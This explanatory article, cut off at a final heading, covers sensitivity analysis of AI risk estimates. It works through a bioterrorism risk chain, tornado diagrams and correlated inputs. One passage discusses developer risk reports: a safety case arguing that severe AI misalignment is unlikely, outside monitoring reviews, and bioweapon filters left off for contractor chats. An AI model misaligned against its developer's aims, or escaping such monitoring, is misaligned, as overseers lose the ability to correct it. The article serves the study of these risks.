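# Sensitivity analysis and key-assumptions checks for finding optimistic inputs in AI risk estimates

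## How an AI risk estimate is built and where optimism enters

An AI risk estimate is a judgement of how likely an AI system is to contribute to a serious harm and how severe that harm would be. Developers use these estimates to decide whether to release a model and which protections to build first. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash by counting past crashes, but there is no such record for a catastrophe that has not happened yet, so estimators combine smaller quantities, some well measured and some little better than guesses. Sensitivity analysis and key-assumptions checks are ways to examine what went into the estimate. Statisticians and engineers use sensitivity analysis to find the quantities that most affect a result. Intelligence analysts use key-assumptions checks to find the assumptions that would change a decision if they were false.

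An AI risk estimate is usually built as a risk chain, which multiplies the number of actors, the attempts per actor, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm per success. If 1,000 people each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying in a given year, a tenth of attempts succeed and each success kills 500 people, the chain gives an expected 5 deaths a year. Each number or distribution in the chain is an input. An input is optimistic when its value or range makes the risk look lower than the evidence supports. Optimism compounds because the inputs are multiplied, so if three inputs are each set at half their true value, the estimate is one-eighth of its true value. An estimate is fragile if its conclusion changes when inputs move within their plausible ranges.

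### The GovAI model

Luca Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, published a chain short enough to check with a pocket calculator. Righetti works at GovAI, a non-profit that researches AI policy. His chain covers one danger, an epidemic that a lone attacker or a very small group starts on purpose with an engineered virus. (The French non-profit SaferAI has built chains of the same kind for cyberattacks.) He divides the world's potential attackers into people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else. He then runs the chain for each group and adds up the results:

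deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

A is the number of people in the group who could afford the equipment. L is the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory, and O is the share of those who could also overcome obstacles outside the laboratory, such as detection by the police. R, the model's misuse base rate, is the yearly rate at which people set out to do this. E is the chance that a release grows into an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths, and D is the number of deaths if it does.

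Righetti first estimates the baseline risk, the risk without the AI system. He then asks what would change if future systems crossed two thresholds, called "AI Lab Coach" and "AI Ops Coach". A system counts as a lab coach if a randomised trial shows it raises the share of STEM graduates who can do the laboratory work by 10 percentage points. It counts as an ops coach if a panel of national-security judges gives the plans people make with its help an average of 7 out of 9. Arrows in the table mark the inputs he changes.

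| Input | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L, laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| O, operational success | 67% | 26% or 33% | 26% or 33% |
| R, attempts per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| E, release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| D, deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

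Only the rise from 1% to 11% follows directly from the definition of the thresholds. The other changes are judgements. O stays the same even though the scenario includes an operations coach. Righetti reasons that the people who get through the laboratory stage today are unusually able, so they would do well at the next stage too. Once AI helps more ordinary people through the laboratory stage, average ability falls, and he assumes that the coach's help roughly offsets this.

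The estimated yearly probability of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.05%. The 90% ranges (5th to 95th percentile) are 0.02% to 1.4% for the first figure and 0.15% to about 13% for the second. Estimated deaths rise from 2,000 a year (146 to 35,000) to 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000). The difference of 12,000 deaths a year is the marginal risk, the part the AI system adds. Righetti values it at about $100 billion a year, using $8.75 million per life. These figures assume no safeguards.

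Six subject-matter experts and five "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records, then supplied their own values. Their median annual probability rises from 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) to 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%), and their median death toll from 2,000 (100 to 68,000) to 8,000 (550 to 250,000). The six experts alone estimated a smaller rise in deaths, from 5,000 to 7,000. All eleven had seen a draft of Righetti's reasoning, which he acknowledges could have anchored their estimates, so their broad agreement with him is weaker support than if they had not seen it.

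### Multiplying the printed values

The O row needs care before it is used in any multiplication. Righetti defines O as a success rate in the chapter on that input, but his summary tables label the same row "would still be caught or stopped". The label must be a slip, because taking it literally gives a baseline of about 306,000 capable people, and he reports 89,000. The value for the two larger groups also differs between sections. It is 33% in the executive summary, 26% in the later tables, and 50% in the sentence that explains the choice.

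With O as a success rate at 26%, the arithmetic comes out like this:

| Output | Baseline, printed | Baseline, by hand | Scenario, printed | Scenario, by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People able to do it | 89,000 | 124,000 | 981,000 | 1.13 million |
| Epidemics per year | 0.15% | 0.16% | 1.05% | 1.14% |
| Deaths per year | 2,000 | 4,100 | 14,000 | 28,000 |

The probabilities agree to within rounding. Part of the gap in the head-count arises because L for "everyone else" is 0.1% in the summary but 0.05% in the laboratory chapter, and the smaller value lowers the baseline to 98,000. The choice of O matters more. The scenario gives 1.4% a year if O is 33%, and 2.0% if O is 50%, the value in Righetti's explanation. The 2.0% figure is almost double the headline estimate.

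The hand-calculated deaths differ from Righetti's by a factor of two, which rounding cannot explain. The most likely reason is that he describes the 2.5 million for D as a mean but the 2,000 deaths as a median. He draws D from a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail that pulls the mean above the median. If 90% of the distribution lies between 0.1 and 10 million, its median is 1 million and its mean is about 2.7 million. Using 1 million for D gives hand-calculated totals of 1,600 and 11,400 deaths, close to his published figures.

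This matters because he presents the figures as *expected* deaths, and an expected value is a mean. If the output is roughly lognormal, the printed ranges imply means about four times the medians, or some 8,000 deaths a year in the baseline and between 50,000 and 60,000 in the scenario. Only the raw simulation output could confirm this. A reviewer should ask for it, because using the means would also raise the $100 billion about fourfold.

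GovAI's web page for *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives a different set of figures, with a probability rising from 0.1% to 0.6%, about 10,000 deaths and $120 billion. The two probabilities match the reviewers' medians in the PDF, but $120 billion for 10,000 deaths is $12 million per life, which does not fit the PDF's method. It is unclear which version is current, because the web page is undated and the PDF gives only a year. The PDF cites a September 2025 preprint, so it cannot be older than that. Only the PDF gives a full derivation of its figures.

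### Where optimism gets in

Optimism can enter a risk chain through an input's central value or range, a dependence the estimator ignores, or a pathway the chain leaves out.

Optimism can enter through the central values, which can vary widely depending on the data used to set them. Righetti gets about 0.01 attempts per million STEM graduates a year by counting known cases of people who pursued biological weapons, and 0.1 by using attempts on the lives of US presidents as a yardstick. He settles on 0.03. But police do not report every plot they stop. For the poison ricin, public records show roughly 0.3 incidents a year in the United States, while some of the specialists he interviewed felt strongly that the true number of people with the intention is above 10. An estimate based on the public record can therefore be too low by a factor of thirty, even if the arithmetic is correct.

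A range can be optimistic even when its central value is fair. The 90% range for D stops at 10 million deaths. Righetti puts the excess deaths from COVID-19 at 20 million, so the model implies less than a 5% chance of an epidemic as deadly as the most recent pandemic. That may be defensible, since most epidemics are far smaller and a lone attacker may not manage the worst kind. But the choice of how to treat the largest outbreaks has a large effect on the average. When he removes outbreaks above 100 million deaths from most of the published estimates, their averages fall from between 1 and 4.5 million to between 0.4 and 1.1 million.

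Dependences are harder to spot because they have no row in the table. Multiplying averages is only correct if the inputs vary independently. In general the average of a product is

mean(X × Y) = mean(X) × mean(Y) + covariance(X, Y)

and the last term is positive when X and Y tend to be high together. Suppose L and R are both 1 in half the cases and both 3 in the other half. Each averages 2, which suggests a product of 4, but the true average is (1 + 9) / 2 = 5. In the GovAI model the link is plausible: someone who thinks a project has a fair chance of working is more likely to start it. Righetti allows for this by hand when he doubles R for the two less expert groups. Without the doubling, the scenario comes to 0.7% a year instead of 1.1%. His simulations show the same effect on a larger scale. Raising laboratory success among STEM graduates to 10% keeps deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising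 their rate of attempts to one per million keeps them below 33,000. Doing both pushes deaths past 100,000.

If the chain leaves out a pathway, that pathway adds nothing to the estimate, however likely it is. Righetti says his chain excludes state programmes, better-resourced groups, anthrax and chemical weapons. He also holds A fixed, though he notes that AI might lower the financial barrier. These choices don't make the estimate wrong for its stated purpose, but it is misleading to quote its 14,000 deaths a year as "the biological risk from AI".

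Critics can also bias inputs, toward higher risk. Some respondents to an earlier survey that Righetti used put R as high as 100 per million. That would mean 2,000 serious attempts a year among 20 million STEM graduates, but one database lists 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024. Even if the database recorded only one in thirty cases, the total would fall far short of that rate, and Righetti suspects that some respondents misread the question.

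Setting every input to its worst case overstates the risk. Suppose an estimate multiplies five independent lognormal inputs, each with a 90% range from a third of its median to three times its median. A critic who sets all five to their 95th percentile gets 243 times the median estimate, but the 95th percentile of the product is only about 12 times the median. A developer who sets all five to the favourable end of their ranges understates the risk in the same way, getting 1/243 of the median when the 5th percentile of the product is about 1/12.

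### Uncertainty analysis and sensitivity analysis

The ranges around Righetti's results come from a Monte Carlo simulation, a form of uncertainty analysis. A computer draws a value for each input from its distribution, multiplies the values, and repeats this 100,000 times. The spread of the products is the range of the output. This shows how uncertain the estimate is, but not which inputs the uncertainty comes from. Sensitivity analysis shows that by measuring how the output responds to each input or by dividing the output's spread among the inputs.

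Two estimates may have the same 90% range, one because a single input is nearly unknown and the other because ten inputs are each slightly uncertain. Better evidence on one question could narrow the first range considerably but would barely change the second. Righetti traces much of the spread in his estimate to R among biology PhDs and to the tail of epidemic severity, and he offers his one- and two-input plots as a basis for others' sensitivity analyses. The reviewers' ranges widened along the chain, spanning about one order of magnitude for the number of capable people, two for the chance of an epidemic and three for deaths.

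Both kinds of analysis usually deal with parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the numbers. Resampling cannot reveal structural uncertainty, which is doubt about the form of the model. For example, Righetti gives all three groups the same E, but the median expert and the median superforecaster both thought E should differ between groups. He also sorts attackers by education, though he could have used wealth or drive. The range of 146 to 35,000 deaths holds only if those choices are sound. As a modest check, his survey let each reviewer see what the model implied and then override it with an all-things-considered guess. Several did, but the group medians stayed close to the model's results.

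### What developers publish

Few developers' documents would allow the exercise above. The numbers in system cards, which accompany a model's release, are mostly test scores, and Righetti built his chain because a test score does not show how much risk follows from it. When a company does quantify harm, it may cover only severity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as he quotes it, defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, a definition that includes no yearly probability.

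The most complete AI risk documents of late 2026 are probably the risk reports from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that these reports appear every three to six months and should cover threat models, evidence, mitigations and risk analysis. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long and states its main conclusions in words. Its chapter on misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims its developer did not intend) is a safety case, a structured argument in which numbered claims support a conclusion about safety. Two of the claims are that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

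This is a risk chain in prose and is open to the same kinds of optimism. Anthropic even makes a separate claim that its threat modelling is sufficient, which covers whether any pathways were left out. But a reviewer can test the words only after attaching numbers to them. If "somewhat likely to be mitigated" means 55%, then 45% of the harm gets through, compared with 20% if it means 80%.

The rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that the ratings for two of the four threat models had worsened since February, though neither rose above "low". One worsened because a protection was not running. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the filters meant to stop the models from helping with biological weapons did not cover contractors' chats for eleven months, until April 2026. Anyone estimating the risk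 from those chats would have set safeguard efficacy, the share of the added risk that protections remove, too high, and could not have detected the error from the outside.

Outside reviewers have begun to supply some of the missing scrutiny. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, judged that the February report did not adequately support its argument that the risk from automated research and development was "very low". In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR had access to private data that other readers lack. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish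 conceded that heavy redaction makes METR's work harder for others to check, and promised a further report within weeks.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) asks developers who sign its safety chapter to model each systemic risk with state-of-the-art methods and to estimate its probability and severity. The estimates can be in words or figures.

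## One-at-a-time analysis and tornado diagrams, and what they miss when factors multiply

The simplest way to find which inputs drive an estimate is one-at-a-time analysis, in which you change one input, hold the others fixed, and see how far the result moves. Tarantola and Saltelli (2011), in *Sensitivity Analysis should go Global*, call it the most popular kind of sensitivity analysis in the literature. Analysts often plot the results as a tornado diagram, a funnel-shaped bar chart with one bar per input and the widest bar on top. The method works well for models that add their inputs, but the bars leave out a good deal when the inputs are multiplied, as they are in a risk chain.

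### Drawing a tornado diagram

*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) describes one-at-a-time analysis. The analyst sets every input to its central value, moves one input to its minimum and then to its maximum, records the output each time, and resets that input before moving the next. The GovAI model can be used for practice because Righetti gives a 90% range for each of the fourteen inputs in his baseline: A, L, O and R for each of the three groups, plus one E and one D.

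The centre line comes first. With 150,000 biology PhDs, 20% laboratory success, 65% operational success and 0.3 attempts per million people a year, the chain gives 0.00585 capable attempts a year. STEM graduates add 0.00156 and everyone else 0.00026. The total of 0.00767, times 20% for E and 2.5 million for D, comes to about 3,800 deaths a year. (L for "everyone else" is 0.05% here, because that is the value to which Righetti's range belongs.)

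Lowering R for the PhDs to the bottom of its range, 0.03 per million, cuts their attempts to a tenth. With the other two groups unchanged, the total drops to 1,200 deaths. Raising R to the top of its range, 3 per million, increases the total to 30,200. These two totals are the ends of one bar. The table below gives the corresponding totals for the other inputs, except the five with the shortest bars, none of which changes the total by more than a factor of 1.6.

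| Input | 90% range | Deaths a year, low to high | High ÷ low | 100 to 100,000 deaths, log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, deaths in an epidemic | 0.1 to 10 million | 150 to 15,300 | 100 | ░████████████████░░░░░░░ |
| R, biology PhDs | 0.03 to 3 per million | 1,200 to 30,200 | 25 | ░░░░░░░░░███████████░░░░ |
| A, biology PhDs | 40,000 to 400,000 | 1,700 to 8,700 | 5.2 | ░░░░░░░░░░██████░░░░░░░░ |
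| L, biology PhDs | 5% to 50% | 1,600 to 8,200 | 5.0 | ░░░░░░░░░░██████░░░░░░░░ |
| E, release becomes an epidemic | 10% to 40% | 1,900 to 7,700 | 4.0 | ░░░░░░░░░░█████░░░░░░░░░ |
| R, STEM graduates | 0.003 to 0.3 per million | 3,100 to 10,900 | 3.5 | ░░░░░░░░░░░░████░░░░░░░░ |
| R, everyone else | 0.003 to 0.3 per million | 3,700 to 7,600 | 2.0 | ░░░░░░░░░░░░░██░░░░░░░░░ |
| O, biology PhDs | 40% to 100% | 2,700 to 5,400 | 2.0 | ░░░░░░░░░░░░██░░░░░░░░░░ |
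| L, STEM graduates | 0.1% to 4% | 3,100 to 6,200 | 2.0 | ░░░░░░░░░░░░██░░░░░░░░░░ |

The two widest bars are for the two inputs that Righetti names as the main sources of spread in his results, so the diagram serves its basic purpose. The reliability of the rest of the ranking depends on choices that readers of the chart rarely see.

The order of the bars depends partly on the axis. The table ranks them by ratio, which suits a logarithmic scale. On a linear scale, a bar's width is a number of deaths, and R for the PhDs moves to the top because it spans 29,000 deaths, compared with 15,200 for D. R for STEM graduates moves from sixth place to third.

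An analyst can also shorten a bar by splitting its input into pieces. R appears as three bars because the model has three groups, but whatever makes the true rate of attempts higher than expected among PhDs (plots that police never publicise, for instance) probably makes it higher in the other two groups as well. If all three values of R move together, the total runs from 410 to 41,000 deaths, a hundredfold range, the same as D's.

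A tornado diagram depends most on the scenario for which the analyst draws it. In the baseline, PhDs account for 76% of capable attempts, so their inputs fill the top rows. In the scenario with an AI lab coach and ops coach, their share is 21% and the STEM graduates' share is 60%. If R keeps the same relative range in that scenario, from a tenth of its central value to ten times it, the bar for the STEM graduates grows from 3.5-fold to 14-fold and the bar for the PhDs shrinks from 25-fold to 3.6-fold. A reviewer who saw only the baseline diagram would ask for better evidence about the PhDs, even though uncertainty about the STEM graduates has a larger effect on the estimate for the coached scenario.

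### Elasticity, and why the ranges decide the ranking

Some tornado diagrams move every input by the same percentage instead of using a range for each. In a risk chain this gives almost no information. If the output is a pure product,

Y = X₁ × X₂ × … × Xₙ

then raising any one factor by 10% raises Y by exactly 10%, whichever factor it is. Economists call the percentage change in an output per 1% change in an input its elasticity, and in a pure product every elasticity is 1. Shift each input by 20% either way and every bar runs from 80% to 120% of the central estimate. The diagram looks like a brick.

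The GovAI model departs from this slightly because it adds three products, one for each group. E and D have an elasticity of 1, while an input that belongs to one group has an elasticity equal to that group's share of the attempts: 0.76 for PhDs, 0.20 for STEM graduates and 0.03 for everyone else. A 20% change in the number of PhDs, or in their L, O or R, moves the total by 15%.

*RAGS Volume 3 Part A* (2001), the US Environmental Protection Agency's guidance on probabilistic risk assessment, distinguishes two measures of sensitivity. The sensitivity ratio is the elasticity, or the percentage change in the output divided by the percentage change in the input. The sensitivity score is that ratio weighted by some feature of the input, such as its range or variance. In a pure product the ratio is always 1, so the scores differ only by weight. A tornado diagram of a risk chain therefore ranks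 the inputs by the ranges someone chose for them.

This makes it easy to hide an input, on purpose or by accident. For example, if an analyst narrows the range of D, at the top of the table, to between 1 and 4 million but keeps its central value at 2.5 million, the headline estimate stays at 3,800 deaths and D drops from first place to a tie with E. A reader who looks only at the chart would then have no reason to suspect that the severity of the epidemic was the least certain quantity in the model.

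E may be a milder case. Righetti multiplies three judgements of 40%, 50% and 80% to get 16%, then rounds up to 20% with a range of 10% to 40%. Respondents to his earlier survey fell into two camps on the first judgement. If one camp believes 5% and the other 95%, E runs from 2% to 38%, a nineteenfold range instead of a fourfold one, which would put E third in the table. Righetti discounts the survey because some people who answered above 95% seem to have misunderstood the question, and his range may well be the better one. But the length of the fourfold bar doesn't reflect how much the experts disagreed.

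Analysts also have a motive to choose narrow ranges. Saltelli and colleagues cite the econometrician Edward Leamer, who suspected that modellers avoid thorough methods because those methods expose how uncertain the results are. Accounting honestly for all the uncertainty may produce a range too wide for the client to use, which tempts the modeller to "massage" the uncertainty in the inputs until the output looks better. Saltelli and colleagues therefore recommend that, when a model feeds into policy, the analyst check whether anyone has inflated or deflated the input ranges. For a risk chain, the analyst should do this before looking at the bars in the tornado diagram.

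### Six uncertain factors

Suppose a risk chain has six independent inputs whose medians multiply to 100 deaths a year. Each input is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, and has a tenfold 90% range, from about a third of its median to about three times its median. This much uncertainty is ordinary for the GovAI inputs.

The tornado diagram has six identical bars, each running from 32 to 316 deaths. A casual reader would conclude that the answer is uncertain by a factor of ten.

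The true 90% range of the product runs from 6 to about 1,700 deaths, or roughly 280-fold. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, and the spreads of independent quantities add as squares. If w is the width of each 90% range in powers of ten, the width for the product is

w(product) = √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w₆²)

Here each w is 1, so the product has a width of √6, or about 2.45 powers of ten, which is a factor of about 280. Half of all outcomes lie outside the bars, with a quarter above 316 deaths and a quarter below 32.

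The mean is higher still. The mean of a lognormal quantity is exp(σ²/2) times its median, where σ is the standard deviation of its natural logarithm. For each of the six inputs, σ is 0.70 and the factor is only 1.28. For their product, the factor is 1.28 to the sixth power, about 4.3, so the expected toll is roughly 430 deaths a year. That is beyond the end of every bar on the chart, so the diagram does not show the expected number of deaths, which most cost-benefit rules require decision-makers to use.

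The square-root rule can also be used to check someone else's ranges. Righetti's baseline yearly probability of an epidemic has a 70-fold range (0.02% to 1.4%), and his tables give D a 100-fold range. If the two are independent and roughly lognormal, deaths should span about 530-fold, but he reports 146 to 35,000, which is 240-fold. For the AI scenario the rule gives about 600-fold, and he reports about 250-fold. In a more severe scenario he widens the range of D to 1,000-fold, yet the range of deaths is still only about 250-fold. The most likely explanation is that the simulation drew D from a much narrower distribution than the one in the tables. Correcting this would raise the upper end of the baseline modestly, from 35,000 deaths to perhaps 46,000, but would change the severe scenario considerably.

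### When inputs err in the same direction

The 280-fold figure depends on independence, which is seldom safe to assume. If the logarithms of the six inputs have a pairwise correlation ρ, the variance of the product's logarithm is

6σ² × (1 + 5ρ)

With ρ at 0.5 the variance is 3.5 times as large as before. The table shows how much that does to the product.

| | Independent | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
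| 90% range of the product | 280-fold | 2,900-fold | 38,000-fold |
| Mean ÷ median | 4.3 | 19 | 170 |
| Chance that the product lies outside every bar | 50% | 63% | 72% |
| Chance that it exceeds 64 times the median | 0.8% | 4% | 10% |

The tornado diagram is identical in all three columns because it is made by changing one input while holding the others fixed, which cannot show that the inputs tend to move together.

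The last row covers the case where an estimator sets each of six factors at half its true value. The product is then 64 times too low (2 to the sixth power), so a true risk of 6,400 deaths a year appears as 100. Halving one input is an ordinary error, about one standard deviation when the range is tenfold. Six such errors in the same direction would be unlikely if the errors were independent, but with a correlation of 0.5 the chance of a shortfall that large is one in ten.

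Several things could produce such a correlation. One person usually sets all the inputs, often from the same thin public record and with the same attitude to the danger. A developer's staff may hope for a low estimate. A single fact can also affect several inputs. For example, an AI system may teach better than expected, which raises both the share of people who succeed and the number who try.

Multiplying the probabilities of each step can also understate the chance of success, because success at early steps is evidence of skill at later ones. Righetti uses surgery as an analogy. If a procedure has 14 hard steps and the chance of a mistake at each is 3%, multiplying gives 0.97 to the 14th power, a 65% chance of getting through. But a surgeon who has done ten operations without a slip is probably a good surgeon, so the eleventh is safer than 97% suggests. For the same reason, he sets O above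 the roughly 20% that his evidence suggests for novices in general. He adds that if success in the laboratory is mostly luck, the adjustment should be close to zero. A reviewer can therefore question how much of early success he attributes to skill.

Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* illustrates the error with the Clark family, who had two cot deaths. A paediatrician multiplied the probabilities of the two deaths as if they were independent. This was invalid because one cot death in a family changes the probability of another. When events tend to occur together, multiplying their individual probabilities understates the probability that both occur.

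### Stacked conservatism

The reverse mistake is to set every input at its cautious end and present the product as a reasonable upper estimate. Risk assessors call a cautious input conservative, and they call combining many of them stacked conservatism.

In the six-factor chain, the 95th percentile of each input is √10 times its median. Setting all six inputs at their 95th percentiles therefore multiplies the median estimate by 1,000, from 100 deaths a year to 100,000. If the inputs are independent, the probability of a result at least that high is about 3 in 100,000, and the 95th percentile of the output is 1,700 deaths a year. Setting every input at roughly its 75th percentile would also give 1,700.

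Official advice can lead people to set many parameters to conservative values at once. In its guidance on modelling vapours that seep from polluted soil into buildings, ITRC (2026) recommends conservative values for any parameter that is both uncertain and sensitive. For soil type, that means coarse sand, because it gives the highest predicted indoor concentration. This is sensible protection for one or two parameters, but such guidance rarely limits how many can be treated this way. ITRC also notes that there does not seem to be an agreed standard method for sensitivity analysis.

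In the GovAI baseline, setting all fourteen inputs to the bottom of their 90% ranges gives 0.3 deaths a year, and setting them all to the top gives 4.4 million. Righetti's simulated range is 146 to 35,000. None of the top values is absurd on its own, but together they imply more than one capable attempt every year and an epidemic roughly every other year. That can be ruled out, because the world has never had a deliberate epidemic of this kind.

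Righetti estimates one of the inputs, the number of biology PhDs, by multiplying four uncertain figures: graduates per year, number of year groups, the share who could afford the equipment, and a factor for the rest of the world. The four lowest values multiply to 4,800 people and the four highest to 531,000, a 110-fold range. The square-root rule gives about 12-fold. He reports 20,000 to 200,000, a tenfold range, so his simulation and the rule agree here.

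If the inputs are correlated at ρ = 0.5 rather than independent, the probability that their product is at least 1,000 times the median rises from 0.003% to 1.6%. A cautious assessor who believes that one hidden cause drives most of the inputs therefore has some justification for setting them high together, but she should name the cause and model it. Otherwise nobody can tell whether her pessimism comes from evidence or temperament.

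Stacking, or setting every input to its worst value at once, is legitimate only as a quick screen. If the product is still acceptable, the assessor can stop. She learns very little from an unacceptable product, because almost any chain of six or more uncertain factors will look alarming with all of them at the 95th percentile.

### The unexplored corners

In *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, Saltelli and Annoni (2010) use geometry to argue against one-at-a-time analysis in general. If three inputs are each scaled so that their ranges have length 1, the possible combinations fill a cube, with the central estimate in the middle. Moving one input to the end of its range reaches the centre of a face, but never a corner, where all three inputs are at the ends of their ranges. All the points the method tests lie within the sphere that just touches the faces, which fills about 52%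 of the cube.

With more inputs the sphere shrinks quickly relative to the box. For n inputs the fraction is

π^(n/2) ÷ (Γ(n/2 + 1) × 2ⁿ)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. At six inputs the sphere fills 8% of the box. At ten it fills 0.25%, which is the source of the often-quoted figure that one-at-a-time analysis leaves 99.75% of the input space unexplored. At fourteen, the number in the GovAI baseline, it fills about 0.004%. Even this flatters the method, as Saltelli and colleagues point out, since the points lie on a cross of thin lines and do not fill the sphere.

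How much the untested combinations of inputs matter depends on how the model behaves there. Andrea Saltelli, in UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016), gives the example of a chemical reaction that becomes explosive only for certain combinations of inputs, which an analyst who changes one input at a time will never see. If the model is linear, the effect of an input is the same everywhere, and Saltelli accepts that one-at-a-time results are good. A pure product is not linear, but its logarithm is, so an analyst can work out the value at any corner from the tornado diagram by multiplying the central estimate by the ratios from the separate bars, not by adding the differences.

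The GovAI model is not quite a pure product, so changing two inputs together can raise its estimate by more than multiplying their separate effects would predict. This happens with the two inputs for STEM graduates that Righetti varies together. With the printed central values for everything else, raising L to 10% gives 10,900 deaths, and raising R to one per million gives 29,100. Adding the two increases to the baseline predicts 36,000 deaths when both change, and multiplying the two ratios predicts 82,000, but the model gives 263,000. Each change makes STEM graduates a larger part of the total, which increases the effect of the other change. Righetti's own two-input simulations show the same kind of jump, and he warns that ignoring such interactions could lead to a large underestimate of the risk.

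In *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019) checked how common the problem is. They searched for papers from 2012 to 2017 on models, uncertainty and sensitivity analysis, found around 6,000, and took the twenty most cited in each of 19 fields, expecting these to show each field at its best. They discarded papers with no real analysis, which left 280. Of these, 42% failed the elementary requirement to explore the space of inputs properly.

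The 2017 preprint gives 42% in its summary table, where the only categories are "one at a time" and "global", but its text gives 34% one-at-a-time, 41% global and 25% unclear or absent. An earlier study by some of the same researchers reported 96% for 2014. That study searched for keywords instead of reading the papers, so it missed simple global methods and counted many papers that used "sensitivity analysis" to mean something else. The 42% is more reliable, but it measures how many papers used unsuitable methods and gives little indication of how many reached a wrong conclusion. A one-at-a-time analysis of a linear model would have been fine, but the reviewers could identify only 7% or 8% of the models as linear.

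In medicine, the review found 30 one-at-a-time analyses and 26 global ones. Authors often ran a full Monte Carlo simulation to find the range of the result, then drew a tornado diagram to explain it. This is better than the diagram alone, because the simulation includes cases where several inputs are extreme at once. But the ranking of inputs still comes from the weaker method, which varies them one at a time.

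Saltelli and colleagues give several reasons why modellers keep using one-at-a-time analysis. Changing many inputs at once is more likely to crash the model. Modellers also trust their central estimate and don't like to stray far from it. And when only one input changes, there is no doubt about what caused the effect. This last reason is a real advantage, and it explains why tornado diagrams are still shown to committees. Even so, regulators have asked for more for years. Slides from a 2010 seminar by the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, quote the Commission's 2009 guidelines, which say that a sensitivity analysis can also explore how key parameters interact.

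### The multi-stage fallacy

A problem similar to the halving problem arises in arguments about AI and other speculative risks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and human reasoning, has argued that people who split an event into many stages and multiply the probabilities tend to get a number that is much too low, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, jefftk (2016) quotes the charge and replies to it, since Yudkowsky had used one of jefftk's posts as a bad example.

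Yudkowsky's main complaint is that people multiply the plain probability of each stage, when they need its probability given that all the earlier stages happened. Those who know the rule still adjust too little, because imagining four surprising events changes their minds less than watching the events happen would. He also says that people forget alternative routes, so a stage that isn't strictly necessary still lowers the total. And people prefer moderate numbers. Six stages at 50% each give 1.6%, and a motivated sceptic can always lower the total further by adding another stage.

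A small example shows how large the conditioning error can be. Suppose the world is one of two kinds, equally likely. In the first, each of six stages has a 90% chance of success, and in the second, 10%. Considered alone, each stage has a 50% chance of success, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6%. The correct probability that all six succeed is 27%, which is 17 times higher. It is half of 0.9 to the sixth power, plus a negligible contribution from the second kind of world. Each success is evidence of being in the first kind of world, so the probability of success, given that all earlier stages succeeded, is 50% for the first stage, 82% for the second, 89% for the third and about 90% after that.

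Multiplying is still valid, because P(A, B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) is a theorem. jefftk's estimate concerned cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later. He replies that he used conditional probabilities and said so in a footnote. He considered the alternative routes and put the main one below 0.1%. He wanted cryonics to work and had fixed in advance the probability at which he would sign up, so he was not a motivated sceptic. He concedes that it is very hard to absorb an imagined surprise fully, and says this is a reason to take such estimates less seriously. He also admits that his first version had so many categories of "other" failures that they added up to a 75% chance of failure.

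His broader defence is that splitting a question into steps makes people think about each one. He adds that businesses routinely use the method to predict how many website visitors will buy something, and that it works much better than guessing the final rate directly. That is a fair point about websites, where companies can measure each step and correct their estimates, but it applies less well to an event that has never happened. The evidence for a general bias is also thin. It consists of the cryonics post and the forecaster Nate Silver's "six stages" argument against Donald Trump winning the nomination in 2016, and jefftk is right that two examples cannot show which way the method errs on average.

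The criticism applies unevenly to a chain like GovAI's. The warning about conditional probabilities fits O well, and Righetti adjusted for it. Before the adjustment, one of his methods for O was itself a small multi-stage estimate, with four obstacles and a 30% chance of failing at each, which gives a 24% chance of passing all four. The warning about alternative routes fits partly, because he sums over three groups of people but leaves out other weapons and larger organisations.

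The preference for moderate numbers may work in the opposite direction here and raise the estimated risk. R is 0.3 attempts per million people a year for biology PhDs and lower for the other two groups, and people who avoid extreme values tend to set such small numbers too high. The same preference lowers the estimate when the true probability of a stage is close to 1. A reviewer therefore can't correct for the fallacy by applying a standard multiplier. She has to check whether each input is nearer to zero or one and whether it was asked as a conditional question.

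Just as a sceptic can lower an estimate by adding stages to an argument, a pessimist can raise one by adding alternative routes to disaster. If someone lists ten independent routes and gives each a modest-sounding 5%, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is about 40%.

### When a tornado diagram is still useful

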